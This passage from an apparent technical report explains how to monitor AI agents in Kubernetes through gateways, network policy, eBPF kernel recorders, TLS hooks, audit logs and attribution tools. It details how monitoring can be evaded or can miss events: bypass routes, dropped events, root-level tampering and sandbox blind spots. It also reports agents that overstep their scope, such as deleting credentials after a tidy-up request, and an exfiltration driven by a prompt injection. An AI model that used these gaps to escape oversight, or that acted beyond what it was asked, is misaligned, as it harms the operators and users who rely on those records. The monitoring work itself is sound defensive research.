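| Step 8 (the nightly export) | Nothing | Nothing; pod D would need its own sidecar | Pod D's connections, if captured |

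A model can also decline a request in ordinary text. The provider returns status 200 for such an answer, so only a gateway that records or classifies the text can count it as a refusal.

The node proxy does better in the last two rows because it covers the steps that the gateway misses, although it captures no content. Pod D is especially awkward for sidecars. According to Istio, a sidecar's long life complicates Kubernetes Jobs, which are supposed to end when their work is done, so some operators may leave sidecars out of such pods.

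Speed is a poor reason to choose between them for AI traffic, because the differences are tiny compared with the time a model call takes. Istio reports latencies of 0.63 to 0.88 milliseconds for sidecars, 0.16 to 0.20 for the node proxy and 0.40 to 0.50 for a waypoint, while the model call in the log entry above took 2,610 milliseconds.

The categories are also beginning to merge. Istio's *Use agentgateway* explains how to run agentgateway, a proxy built for model and MCP traffic, as a waypoint in a mesh. The feature is off by default.

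### MCP traffic and denied calls

An ordinary HTTP log is of little use for MCP, because calls to different tools on a server usually go to the same address. The name of the tool is in the body of the message. In step 3 the agent program would send something like this:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_invoices",
            "arguments": {"status": "overdue"}}}
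```

A general-purpose proxy would log an MCP tool call as a POST request with status 200, even if the tool deletes invoices. It would often log a failed call the same way, since MCP servers can report a tool's error inside a successful HTTP response. A gateway that parses MCP can record details missing from that log. Envoy AI Gateway, for instance, makes the MCP session and method available to its access log.

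An MCP gateway can also apply rules to arguments. Podala Narasimha argues that a list of permitted tools isn't enough, because the harm often comes from the argument. For example, changing the number of copies of a service is routine, but setting it to zero shuts the service down. In this design, the gateway sends the agent, user, tool and arguments to a policy engine, which permits the call, refuses it or asks for a person's approval. The gateway also stores a hash of each tool's description when an administrator approves the tool. If the description later changes, the gateway quarantines the server, because a model reads these descriptions and may follow an instruction hidden in one.

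The gateway logs the calls it refuses, and few other records show actions that were attempted but never happened. If the invoice company's agent could create CronJobs only through a tool behind the gateway, and the rules forbade it, the log would contain the attempted schedule and command. Podala Narasimha calls a spike in denied calls a strong signal that someone is trying to redirect the agent with planted text.

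That claim is plausible but, like the rest of the design, unmeasured. An expired credential or a badly written rule can also cause a burst of denials, especially if the agent keeps retrying. A single refused CronJob would not be a spike, and an agent that does damage through permitted calls causes no denials. Denied calls are therefore more useful as a reason to investigate than as a measure of how safely an agent behaves.

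Operators can lose the context of a denial through their own log settings. To save storage, agentgateway can be configured to keep only entries with a status of 400 or above. In the invoice example, that filter would keep the 403 refusal and discard the successful call whose response led to it.

### Streamed responses

Most chat applications stream the model's response so that the user can start reading before the model has finished. The inference server sends tokens one or a few at a time, as it generates them. A gateway that only logs can pass these fragments on and assemble a copy, but one that filters must either hold text back to check it first or release it unchecked.

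Suppose the model generates 80 tokens a second and the answer has 800 tokens. A filter that checks the whole answer at once must wait 800 / 80 = 10 seconds, and the employee sees nothing until then. A filter that checks windows of 50 tokens waits 50 / 80 = 0.625 seconds for each one, so the first words appear after about 0.6 seconds plus the time for the check. The last words arrive at about the same time with either filter, as long as checking a window takes less time than generating the next one.

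Checking a response in separate windows loses context. A 50-token window holds fewer than 40 English words, so a rule such as "no answer may list more than 20 customers" can't be applied to one window alone. Even a short item, such as an account number, can start in one window and end in the next. Filters deal with this by carrying some tokens over to the next check. If a filter carries over k tokens, any item of up to k + 1 tokens will appear whole in at least one check, but the client may already have received the first part of the item by then.

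Products handle the choice differently:

- AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default in which the service holds each part of the response until it has scanned it.
- NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails checks chunks of 200 tokens when streaming is on, with 50 carried over. By default it sends each chunk to the client before checking it. At 80 tokens a second, a chunk takes 2.5 seconds to fill.
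- F5's product returns a single complete response even if the client asked for a stream.
- Cloudflare's filter checks streamed responses on its REST API and logs the result, but the client receives the full text regardless.

If a log entry shows that a filter flagged a response, the user may therefore never have seen the text, or may have already read it. An investigator needs to know the setting to tell which. The status code doesn't help because the server sends it before the body, so the log can still show 200 when the filter cuts off an answer halfway.

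Tool calls are easier to hold back than text. Their arguments also arrive in pieces, such as `{"sta`, `tus": "over` and `due"}`, but the agent program can't run the call until it has them all, so holding the pieces for a check delays the call only by the length of the check. In its blocking mode, Cisco AI Defense scans text as it streams but holds back tool-call fragments until it has inspected the whole call. This seems the better default for an agent that can change things, because the tool call usually does more damage than the text next to it.

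### Making the route mandatory

A gateway's log is complete only if every call it is meant to record passes through the gateway. If pod A can also reach the model provider directly, a log with no suspicious calls shows only that none went through the gateway.

A mesh alone does not meet this condition. Istio's *Security Best Practices* says that operators should not rely on the mesh to capture all traffic, and that its setting for blocking undeclared outside services is only best-effort. It recommends an egress gateway, a proxy through which traffic leaves the mesh, and a Kubernetes network policy that blocks traffic from leaving any other way.

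Kubernetes normally lets a pod connect to any address. A network policy changes this for the pods it covers. Under default-deny, the policy first forbids all outgoing connections and then lists exceptions. The cluster's network software enforces these rules outside the pod, so a program in the pod can't lift them unless it has permission to edit the policy or control of the node. For the invoice company, the list could be short:

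| Source | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|
| Pod A (agent program) | Cluster DNS, the gateway |
| Gateway | Cluster DNS, the model provider, pod B |
| Pod B (tool server) | Cluster DNS, pod C |
| Any other pod in the namespace, including pod D | None |

These rules would stop step 7, and the last row is a second safeguard. If the agent still created the CronJob in the same namespace, pod D would start each night but could not reach the database or the storage service.

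Whether the gateway's log is complete depends on which destinations agents can reach directly. The sample policy in Podala Narasimha's paper lets agent pods connect directly to the model endpoint and treats routing model calls through the gateway as optional. This policy is enough to control tools behind the gateway, but the gateway's log would not be a complete record of prompts. A company that wants a complete record has to remove the model endpoint from the agent's list of allowed destinations.

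The gateway still needs a route to the provider, whose IP addresses can change. Ordinary network policies match IP addresses, so the operator needs an extension that matches host names. According to Podala Narasimha, the managed Kubernetes services of Microsoft and Google offered this in late 2026, while users of Amazon's service had to install the networking tool Cilium or force traffic through an egress proxy. Google Cloud's *Best Practices for using Cloud Service Mesh egress gateways on GKE clusters* puts the egress proxies on dedicated nodes, so that cloud firewall rules, which are separate from the cluster's own rules, can treat those nodes differently from the ones that run applications.

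The company can also give the provider's API key only to the gateway, so that a pod that reached the provider by another route would have no key for the company's account. To check whether the gateway's log is complete, the operator can compare it with the provider's usage report. The two should match after allowing for cached tokens.

Workloads may still find other routes or misuse a service the policy allows, as the July 2026 intrusion showed. In *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach*, GitLab (2026) advises operators to restrict what each allowed service can connect to and monitor it for unusual traffic.

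A second, independent observation point covers part of this gap. Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* argues for combining a kernel recorder with a proxy that terminates TLS, because the kernel's records include attempts to bypass the gateway and the proxy can read content. Tigera sells Kubernetes security software, but its argument follows from where the two components sit. In the invoice example, any connection from pod A to an address other than DNS or the gateway would be worth an alert, whatever it contained. This works less well against misuse of an allowed service, because the connection goes to a permitted address, so the operator would also need records from that service.

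### What never reaches a gateway

A gateway can record what goes into the provider's service and what comes out, but not the work in between, such as tools the provider runs on its own servers or reasoning text it withholds. A call might take 30 seconds because the model generated a long hidden passage, the provider ran a web search, or the servers were busy. The gateway would log the same duration in each case, although a usage report in the response might narrow down the cause.

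Hosting the model doesn't remove this limit, because the gateway still sits in front of the inference server. *Beyond Microservices* explains that traces of model inference often remain inside the inference service, where one program queues requests, groups them into batches and runs the model. To follow those stages, an operator has to instrument that service.

Local actions, such as reading a file, running a script or calling a tool server in a subprocess, don't reach the gateway either. Some of their results appear in the gateway's log later, because the agent program usually includes the result of a tool call in its next request to the model. If the agent had read a configuration file before answering the question about invoices, the file's text could have appeared in the second prompt.

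The agent program ran the command in step 6 after the last model call, so no later prompt contains its result, and the gateway's log doesn't show whether it succeeded.

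## What the host kernel and the cluster's control plane record

The node's kernel can record whether the agent program ran the command in step 6 of the invoice example, because no program in pod A can start another without a request to the kernel. The gateway's log does not show whether the command ran. The control plane keeps a separate record of the request that created the CronJob.

### System calls in the invoice example

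The containers on a node normally share one kernel, so a recorder in that kernel captures system calls from all of them, including calls made by a script that a model has just written. But a process can compute in its own memory without making a system call, so kernel events don't show how an inference server arrived at an answer.

The invoice query would produce roughly these system calls, although the exact names depend on the programming language and its libraries:

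| Step | Process | Main system calls | What they show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3, 5 | Agent program, pod A | socket, connect, write, read | Connections to the gateway; the content is encrypted |
| 3–4 | Tool server, pod B | accept4, read, connect, write | A call from the gateway, then a connection to pod C |
| 4 | Database, pod C | accept4, read, pread64, write | A connection from pod B; file reads if the rows weren't already in memory |
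| 6 | Agent program, pod A | clone, execve | A new process, its program file and its arguments |
| 7 | Command-line client, pod A | openat, connect, write, read, exit_group | The client opens a credential file, contacts the API server and ends |
| 8 | Export program, pod D | execve, openat, connect, read, write | Connections to pod C and to the storage service |

The execve call in step 6 is the most useful of these. With invented values, a recorder might store it like this:

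```
14:02:15.9  execve  node-2  pod=finance/assistant  pid=4127
  parent=python3 (3980)
  args=kubectl create cronjob overdue-export --schedule=@daily ...
```

The default trace and the default gateway log omit this command, but the kernel recorder captures it because a program's arguments are part of the execve call. If the client had read the CronJob's specification from a file, the recorder would have captured the file's name but not the specification.

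Records of tool calls can't replace the kernel's record. Prempti, an experimental tool, checks a coding agent's tool calls against rules before they run. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) gives the example of an agent that compiles a program and then starts it. Prempti's events include the compiler command and the new program's name, but not what the program does while running.

The scheduler may place pod D on a different node from pod A, so an operator who wants to capture both steps 6 and 8 needs a recorder on every node.

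### How an eBPF program records an event

Most current kernel recorders use eBPF. *eBPF Documentation* describes how a program gets into the kernel, and a monitoring tool adds the last two steps:

1. A developer writes the program, usually in a restricted form of C, and a compiler translates it into bytecode, a set of instructions that doesn't depend on the type of processor.
2. A process on the node loads the bytecode with a system call named bpf. Unless an administrator has opened eBPF to ordinary users, this process needs root rights or a specific privilege, CAP_BPF.
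3. The verifier, a part of the kernel, examines every path through the program. It rejects a program that might never finish, that could access memory out of bounds, or that is too large or complex to analyse.
4. The kernel translates the bytecode into machine instructions.
5. The loading process attaches the program to a hook. This can be a fixed point such as the start of a system call, almost any function in the kernel (a kernel probe), or a function in an ordinary program or library (a user probe).
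6. Whenever a process reaches the hook, the kernel runs the eBPF program. It reads the arguments, discards events that its filter excludes, and writes the rest to a buffer.
7. A collector, which is an ordinary program on the node, reads the buffer, adds the pod's name and sends the records on.

The verifier checks only that a program is safe to run, so a recorder that misses half of the relevant events can still pass. The verifier's limits also restrict what a recorder can do. An eBPF program has 512 bytes of stack memory, and *AgentLoupe* (2026) names the small stack and the instruction limit as a difficulty in recognising model traffic inside the kernel.

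A hook at the start of an operation records attempts, including those that fail. *Agent-Warden* hooks the return of file operations instead, so that a denied read doesn't count as a flow of data. But an operator who wants to know whether an agent tried to open a forbidden file needs a record of failed attempts.

Pods don't exist at the kernel level, so the collector has to work out which pod an event came from. *Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) does this through control groups. The kubelet names each pod's control group after the pod's unique ID, and the collector looks up that ID in a list it refreshes from the API server. A very short-lived pod could start and finish between two refreshes, leaving its events with an ID but no pod name. The design also stores a hash of the program file, so renaming a program doesn't disguise it.

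### Filters and lost events

A busy node makes far more system calls than operators want to store, so Tetragon, an open-source tool for recording and blocking kernel events, filters them inside the kernel. According to Tetragon's *Selectors*, a rule can filter on the value of an argument, the process, the program's path, its namespaces or its privileges. The maintainers of Falco, another open-source monitor, point out that the application waits while the eBPF program that does the filtering runs, so a complicated filter can slow the application down. The program can also use only the raw arguments of one call.

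Filters can exclude relevant events. Zheng and colleagues keep only events from the agent's process and its descendants, which removes most of the noise. In the invoice example, this filter would keep the command-line client and drop the nightly export. Pod D's processes descend from the container runtime on their node, not from the agent.

Events that pass the filter can still get lost on the way to the collector because the buffer has a fixed size. *BPF ring buffer*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that when the buffer is full, a program's attempt to reserve space fails immediately. The application continues normally, but the event is not recorded. Suppose the buffer has room for 40,000 records, 10,000 arrive each second and the collector reads 6,000. The backlog grows by 4,000 records a second, so the buffer fills in 10 seconds. After that, 40% of events are lost until activity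 drops.

Falco's maintainers have collected rough figures from users, which they advise treating with caution. Fewer than about 1,000 events per second per processor core usually cause no trouble, and above 3,000 the collector may struggle to keep up. The maintainers suggest accepting a loss of 1–2% of events on the busiest servers. Even a loss that small could include the single unusual command a monitor needs to detect, because losses come in bursts, such as during a large software build. An agent that builds software may start its one important process during such a burst.

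Falco counts the system call events it drops. Falco's *Actions For Dropped System Call Events*, written for an older version, lists four possible reactions: ignore the loss, log it, raise an alert or stop Falco. If the loss is ignored, the record looks complete even though events are missing. An operator can also record fewer types of system call, which loses information too, but the operator chooses what to leave out.

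Measured slowdowns for agent workloads have been small. *Agent-Warden* added 0.2% to running time on one machine and 3.5% on another, in a test that repeated process and file operations 1,000 times. Zheng and colleagues report an average slowdown of 2.9% across three coding tasks and 4.9% on the worst task, but they ran each task only three times.

### Reading text at the TLS library

A hook on the write system call captures only ciphertext if the application uses TLS, because the TLS library has already encrypted the data. A user probe on the library itself can copy the text earlier. OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, has the functions SSL_write for sending and SSL_read for receiving. The agent program's first model call would go as follows:

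1. The agent program calls SSL_write and passes it the address and length of the prompt in memory.
2. The hook at the start of SSL_write runs and copies the prompt to the buffer.
3. The library encrypts the prompt and hands the ciphertext to the kernel to send.
4. When the response arrives, the agent program calls SSL_read with the address of an empty piece of memory. A hook at the start of the function notes the address.
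5. The library decrypts the response into that memory. A second hook, at the function's return, copies the text.

Certificate pinning defeats an intercepting proxy but doesn't affect this method, because the program still has its TLS connection to the real server. The operator doesn't need to install a certificate or hold a key. The hooks can also capture a model call that never went through the gateway.

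The collector then has to reassemble the text. The second model call had 4,620 input tokens, or about 18,000 characters at four characters per token, which is far more than the 512-byte stack can hold. A streamed response arrives over many SSL_read calls. If the recorder truncates long text or misses a piece, the stored text is incomplete.

Each library needs its own hooks. If a program loads OpenSSL as a separate file, the recorder can find SSL_write by name. If the developers compiled OpenSSL into the program, the function is in the program file, possibly without its name. Go programs usually use Go's own TLS package, whose functions have different names and take arguments differently. Gopalakrishna demonstrated capture for these three cases with two eBPF programs. Containers add work because each image can contain its own copy of a library, and an update can move the function.

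A missing hook produces no error. The recorder shows an encrypted connection without its text, as it would for an application that nobody had tried to hook. Hooks on TLS libraries are therefore weaker evidence than hooks on system calls. A program in an ordinary container needs the kernel to reach the network, but it doesn't have to use a library that the operator has hooked.

Commercial products already offer this kind of monitoring. New Relic's *eBPF AI monitoring* describes an agent that detects calls to Google Gemini, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock without changes to the application. The agent doesn't report calls to other providers as AI traffic, so a company that hosts its own model would need something else. New Relic leaves out the text of prompts and responses unless the customer asks for it, and the agent doesn't mask sensitive data itself. Storing prompts raises the same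 problems here as in application traces, and an application's developers also may not know that someone is copying its text.

### A detection rule and an enforcement rule

Falco compares events with rules and raises an alert when one matches. One of the rules in Falco's *Rules Examples* amounts to this in plain words:

> If a process inside a container starts the shell bash, and the program that started it was neither bash nor Docker, raise a warning. Include the user, the container, the parent program and the full command.

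The rule suits a container that runs a web server, where nobody should be opening a shell. In pod A, though, it could fire for every harmless command the invoice assistant runs, because agent programs often run commands through a shell. A better rule for pod A would list the few programs the assistant needs and raise an alert when any other program starts. That rule would raise few alerts, and one of them would be for the start of kubectl.

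Tetragon can intervene as well as record. Podala Narasimha gives a rule for sandboxes, pods that run model-written code:

> If a process in a sandbox pod opens a file in a directory where Kubernetes or AWS stores service-account tokens, kill the process.

A pod calls the API server under an identity called a service account and proves that identity with a token. The client in step 7 would normally read this token before contacting the API server. Applied to pod A, the rule would have killed the client before it could create the CronJob. It would also kill the agent program if that program used a token from the same directory to identify itself to the gateway. The rule is meant for pods that have no reason to hold a token, and it works best there.

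Killing a process does not always prevent the action that triggered the rule. Tetragon's *Enforcement* warns that when the kill signal arrives during a write, the data may still reach the file. To prevent the action, the rule has to replace the call's return value, so that the kernel skips the operation and the program receives an error. *Enforcement* recommends using both the kill signal and the replaced return value when the operation must not complete.

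Gopalakrishna's design holds each new connection from a pod until a separate program approves it. If no approval arrives before a deadline, the connection fails. Holding connections this way added a median of 4.3 milliseconds per connection in a single-machine test, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes. The design enforces the program's decisions but doesn't specify how the program should make good ones.

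### Audit logs of the cluster and the cloud

Kernel events show that kubectl connected to the API server. The API server's audit log shows what it asked for and whether it succeeded. Here is the entry for step 7, again with invented values:

```
14:02:16  create  cronjobs  finance/overdue-export  status=201
  user=system:serviceaccount:finance:assistant
  source=10.0.3.17  client=kubectl
```

Almost every change to a Kubernetes cluster goes through the API server, so this log records three kinds of event that matter for agents: changes of permission, such as a new role for a service account; new workloads, including CronJobs; and the use of credentials, since each entry identifies the account that made the request. The log also includes requests to read a stored secret or issue a new token, and requests that the API server refused. Podala Narasimha proposes building a baseline for each agent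 and raising an alert when the agent performs a new type of operation, appears in a new namespace or makes an unusual number of requests.

As with traces and gateways, the level of detail depends on a setting. An API server writes no audit log until someone gives it a policy, and the policy determines whether an entry includes only metadata, as above, or also the request body. The schedule "@daily" and the export command are in the body, so a metadata-only log would show that the assistant created a CronJob but not what it was for.

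The account in the log entry belongs to the assistant, so the entry doesn't show which employee was using the assistant. Podala Narasimha suggests user impersonation, in which the assistant names the person it is working for in its request. The API server then checks that person's permissions and logs both identities. This works only if an administrator has limited which users the assistant may name.

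At midnight, the control plane's controllers create pod D, so the audit log records its creation under one of their accounts. An analyst who filtered the log by the assistant's account would find the request at 14:02 but none of the nightly exports.

Cloud providers keep their own audit logs, such as AWS CloudTrail, Azure Monitor and Google's Cloud Audit Logs. When pod D writes to the storage service with short-lived credentials tied to its service account, the provider can log that identity with each write. However, AWS and Google do not log individual reads and writes in object storage by default, partly because of the volume. If the company never turned this logging on, the cloud log might show when someone created the storage area or changed its permissions, but none of the exports.

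Security tools can combine these sources with kernel events. Falco reads Kubernetes audit logs through a plugin, which O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Data Sources* distinguishes from Falco's system-call source. The two sources can fail separately, since a full eBPF buffer doesn't affect the audit log and a missing audit policy doesn't affect the kernel recorder.

### How well kernel records resist tampering

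Zheng and colleagues describe the interfaces they monitor as "tamper-proof boundaries". This is nearly true for a program in an ordinary container, because it lacks the privilege to load or remove eBPF programs and its namespaces hide the collector. The kernel also keeps loaded eBPF programs in read-only memory and, according to *eBPF Documentation*, crashes if anything tries to modify them.

The claim fails when a person or program has root rights on the node, since either can then stop the collector, remove its hooks and change records stored on the node's disk. Some containers have these rights because an administrator has marked them as privileged or given them access to the host's files. Podala Narasimha would forbid both settings for agents through Kubernetes's "restricted" security standard.

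None of the agent-monitoring work tests this case. *Agent-Warden* assumes that the kernel and the component that loads its programs are trustworthy. Gopalakrishna ran 36 checks against an adversary with full control of the code in a pod, but excluded adversaries with root on the node. These limits are reasonable for a prototype, but they mean that "tamper-proof" depends on the assumption that the attacker has not gained root on the node or compromised the kernel or the loader.

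Collectors usually run as pods, so an account with wide permissions in the cluster could delete them through the API server without first controlling the node. The audit log would record the deletion, which is another reason to keep the log separate and to give agents no rights over the monitoring namespace.

As with the application's own logs, sending records off the node protects only those already sent, and anything the node sends after an intruder takes control may be false. The earlier records are often what an investigator needs most, because they cover how the intruder got in. An alert for a node that goes silent is also worthwhile, but it would not detect a compromised node that keeps sending plausible records. In that case, the investigator would have to rely on records from outside the node, such as the gateway's log, the audit log and the cloud provider's network data.

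### Runtimes with their own kernel

The stronger isolation that gVisor and Kata Containers offer for model-written code removes much of the kernel record described so far.

gVisor's kernel answers many of a program's system calls itself and makes a smaller set of calls to the host, so a recorder on the host captures gVisor's calls in place of the program's. When a program in a Kata pod starts kubectl, the virtual machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel, handles the execve call and the host has no event for it. The TLS library runs inside the virtual machine too, beyond the reach of the host's hooks.

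In the invoice example, pod A most needs a sandbox because it runs commands that a model wrote. It is also where the host's kernel recorded the most useful event. Pod D might well remain visible, because Kubernetes selects the runtime separately for each pod and a CronJob that doesn't specify one gets the cluster's default.

This creates a problem for Podala Narasimha's design, which applies the token rule to the same sandboxes that it runs under gVisor or Kata. A Tetragon rule in the host's kernel would probably never trigger, because the process it is supposed to kill opens its files through another kernel. The paper reports no test of the combination. An operator who wants both would need to check that the rule works inside the sandbox before relying on it as a second defence.

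Endpoint monitoring has a similar blind spot. Canale and Soulis found that their Windows detector missed agents running inside WSL 2, a Windows feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine with its own kernel.

Several sources remain for a sandboxed pod:

- gVisor can send its own record of system calls to a monitoring program, and Falco can read it. The record then depends on gVisor's kernel, which is the component an attacker would have to compromise to escape.
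- In a Kata pod, an operator can run a recorder inside the guest. It captures ordinary system calls there, but anyone who takes over the guest kernel controls it.
- The host can still measure the sandbox's processor time, memory and disk use, and the addresses and sizes of its network connections.
- The gateway's log and the audit log work as before, since neither depends on the runtime. The creation of the CronJob would appear in the audit log even if nothing on the node recorded the client.

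New tools may narrow the gap. *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026) adds probes for Intel SGX enclaves, which are protected areas of memory, and for library operating systems, which bundle operating-system functions with an application. A probe took about 2.8 microseconds in an enclave and 394 nanoseconds in the simplest case. The paper does not cover gVisor or Kata, but these timings suggest that speed is not the main obstacle. Letting the host observe an isolated workload also requires a new interface between the two, and a company that chose a sandbox because it has few interfaces would have to decide whether the extra records justify adding one.

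## Linking a model's output to the actions that follow

Attribution means establishing which model output led to a given action. The invoice company has to do this itself, because none of the records described so far refers to the others.

Prompts and responses state the purpose of an action but don't show its effects. A response may request a command that fails or that the agent program never runs. System calls show the effects, including every file that a process deleted, but not whether anyone wanted those files deleted.

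### Identical system calls, different requests

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested agents on a folder with five files: two project files, two pieces of trash, and a backup with the only copy of some production credentials. Consider two possible runs on that folder:

1. The user asks the agent to delete everything in the folder, including the old credentials. The agent lists the folder and deletes all five files.
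2. The user asks the agent to tidy up. The agent lists the folder and deletes all five files.

A kernel recorder would store the same system calls for both runs, even though the first user got what they asked for and the second lost the credentials. The second run is similar to a real result in which Claude Code deleted all five files after a short clean-up request.

Qu and colleagues define such an action formally. If A is the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly, then an operation is out of scope when:

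`operation ∉ A, and it changes something or reads from a sensitive location`

System calls are enough to check the second condition, but checking the first requires the prompt. Even with the prompt, the limits of A are often a matter of judgement, because users rarely list what an agent must not do. When the researchers removed the part of the prompt that stated the permitted scope, Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope runs rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

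This behaviour is common enough to matter for monitoring. *SNARE* (2026) found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks across 20 combinations of agent and model. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, since *SNARE* adapts its scenarios to provoke the behaviour.

### Ancestry, timing and arguments

AgentSight, the tool that Zheng and colleagues built, copies the model's responses at the TLS library and records system calls in the kernel. It uses three signals to decide which response led to which action:

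1. Process ancestry: the tool tracks which process started which, so it can trace a command back through any number of child processes to the agent program.
2. Timing: it looks for actions within a short window after a model response, between 100 and 500 milliseconds long.
3. Arguments: it compares file names, web addresses and commands in the response with the arguments of the system calls that follow.

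The three signals would agree in step 6 of the invoice example. The agent program started kubectl, it did so a fraction of a second after the response, and the command's text appears in both records.

AgentSight then gives the combined trace to a second language model, with instructions to read it as a security analyst would. This model returns a written assessment and a confidence score. It can catch a mismatch that no fixed rule covers, such as a build task that ends by uploading system files. But the trace contains text from the agent's prompts, so an instruction planted there could also influence the second model. Zheng and colleagues do not report testing this.

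They measured slowdowns of 3.4% for reading through a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a project, averaging 2.9%. The slowdown in compiling was 0.32 seconds in about 92, which is too small to mean much after three runs.

The rest of the evaluation consists of three case studies:

- An agent had to download and build a program. The project's instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt, and it sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task.
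- A research agent repeated a web search with the same faulty arguments. The second model identified the loop and its cause.
- Six coding agents worked on one repository and produced 3,153 events after merging. The trace showed that some agents were waiting for files that others had locked.

The cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how many of the links among the 37 events were correct, or how often the second model flags an ordinary build. Their claim that the three signals together "definitively establish causal relationships" is stronger than this evidence supports.

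AgentSight has since grown, and its coverage depends on the agent. According to eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, the tool can find the TLS functions inside Claude Code and Gemini CLI, but it cannot trace the code editor Cursor through eBPF, so it reads Cursor's own session files instead. An operator who uses AgentSight to monitor both Claude Code and Cursor therefore gets an independent record of Claude Code but has to rely on what Cursor reports about itself.

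### When several responses fit

Suppose the invoice assistant serves two employees from one agent program. A response in the first conversation arrives at 14:02:15.60 and a response in the second at 14:02:15.75, and both request a list of the cluster's CronJobs. At 14:02:15.90 a kubectl process starts. Its ancestry and arguments don't show which response led to it, because the same agent program handles both conversations and the arguments match both requests. A tool that always matched a process to the response nearest in time would pick the second conversation, which would be wrong whenever the first conversation's command was slow to start.

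*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) argues that joining records by timestamp is unsafe when agents work in parallel, and that a false link is worse than an admitted gap because it can blame one agent for what another did. Their tool links a command in a tool call to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits within a time window, three seconds by default. It marks each link as inferred and not causal.

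In controlled tests, the tool made no link when several processes fitted the command, while a variant that chose the nearest process made false links. The tool could still make a false link when Wong and Chen left the true process out of the record and one similar process remained, because it linked the command to the only candidate. Missing events can therefore cause false links as well as gaps.

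The risk of missing a process depends partly on how the recorder works. On systems without a kernel recorder, ExecWeave takes snapshots of the running processes at fixed intervals. In one test, each child process lived for about 16 milliseconds. Snapshots every 20 milliseconds caught the process in 18 of 30 runs, and snapshots every 500 milliseconds never did. Taking snapshots also slowed the three test workloads by a median of 62% to 409%. A kernel recorder that runs at every process start avoids the gaps between snapshots, but it can still lose events when its buffer is full.

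### A label for each prompt

The nightly export is hard to link to the model's output using AgentSight's signals, even when only one conversation is running. *AgentLoupe* describes a different approach, in which the kernel recorder numbers each new prompt and passes that number on to whatever the resulting processes touch. Each record already contains the number, so nobody has to infer the link afterwards.

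The recorder recognises a prompt by keywords near the start of an encrypted message, which it reads at the TLS library. It attaches a new label to the thread that sent the prompt. From there the label spreads in four ways:

1. A child process inherits its parent's label.
2. When a labelled process writes to a file, the file gets the label. Any process that later opens the file receives it.
3. When a process executes a labelled file, the process receives the file's label.
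4. When a labelled process sends data over a socket (an endpoint for communication between programs), the recorder stores the label with the socket and passes it to the receiving process.

To compare the two methods, suppose first that the invoice assistant runs on a single Linux machine without Kubernetes. In this version, the command in step 6 writes a script called export.sh and adds a line to the schedule file of cron, the usual Linux scheduler. The label is 58.

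| Event | Ancestry and timing (AgentSight) | Label (AgentLoupe) |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02: the agent program sends the employee's question to the model | Records the prompt | Gives the sending thread label 58 |
| 14:02: the agent program starts a shell | Linked: a child process, soon after a response | The shell inherits 58 |
| 14:02: the shell writes export.sh and the schedule | Linked: same process tree | Both files get 58 |
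| Later: cron reads the schedule | Lost: cron does not descend from the agent program | Cron gets 58 |
| Midnight: cron starts export.sh | Lost: outside the tree, and ten hours after the response | The new process gets 58 |
| Midnight: the script connects to the storage service | Lost | The record of the connection includes 58 |

A longer time window would not fix the first method. The window would include ten hours of ordinary activity, and the filter that keeps only events from the agent's descendant processes would still drop cron's events.

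The first case study in *AgentLoupe* is similar to this example. An agent created a scheduled job that later opened a network connection, and the label linked the job to the request that led to it. The recorder stored 165 log entries. In the second case study, one session wrote a harmful instruction to a file that agents read when they start, and an independent session later followed the instruction. The file's label linked the two sessions, and the recorder stored 126 entries.

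A label is less precise than a separate identifier for each model response. In the first case study, five model interactions shared one label. In the invoice example, label 58 would lead an investigator to the employee's question and everything that followed from it, but the investigator would still have to find the response containing the export request. Labels could also be wrong if one thread serves two conversations, because a command from the first could get the label of the second. The paper reports no test of this.

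The slowdown, averaged over five runs, was 4.5% for reading through a repository, 8.0% for writing code and 7.7% for compiling. With label spreading switched off, it was 1.7%, 3.1% and −0.1%, so label spreading causes most of the slowdown. Without it, compiling ran slightly faster with the recorder than with no recorder, which gives an idea of the noise in these figures. AgentSight slowed the same tasks by 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%.

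### How labels spread too far

The cron example also contains a mistake that the table does not show. Cron gets label 58 when it reads the schedule, and child processes inherit their parent's label, so the nightly backup and every other job that cron starts would get 58 too. An investigator who searched for 58 would find the export among dozens of unrelated events. Researchers call this problem dependency explosion. It affects most systems that track information this way because, given enough time, shared files connect nearly everything on a machine.

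AgentLoupe's main limit is that every independent prompt starts a new label. For example, an agent program that opens a file labelled 58 receives that label. When a user then sends the program a new question, the recorder assigns label 59 and stores one entry linking 59 to 58. An investigator can follow the link, but the events under each label stay separate. Two further checks stop an old label from replacing a newer one and keep labels from one session out of another. The recorder logs the transfers it refuses.

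None of this helps much with cron, which never sends a prompt and so never gets a new label that way. An operator can exclude particular programs or files, or let labels expire after a set time. But if the company excluded cron, the label would no longer reach the export through the scheduler, though the script file could still pass it on. If labels expired after six hours, label 58 would be gone before midnight, and the export would have no label at all.

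*AgentLoupe* acknowledges that we don't know how often the method makes false links or misses true ones, and it calls for tests on runs where researchers know the correct chain. Until those tests are done, its description of the links as "definitive" refers to the method's design rather than its measured accuracy. An operator could treat a label as a strong lead and check the path the label took before blaming anyone for the result.

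### Tracking processes and files without the prompts

*Agent-Warden* follows similar paths through the system but doesn't read prompts at all. Its recorder marks a process or file as connected with a monitored agent, and four rules spread the mark:

1. A child process inherits its parent's mark.
2. A file gets the mark when a marked process successfully writes to it.
3. An unmarked process gets the mark when it successfully reads data from a marked file.
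4. When a marked child process ends, its parent gets the mark.

The third rule is stricter than AgentLoupe's, which only requires opening a file. The fourth is deliberately loose so that very short-lived helper processes stay connected to the agent, but it also marks a parent that never used anything its child produced.

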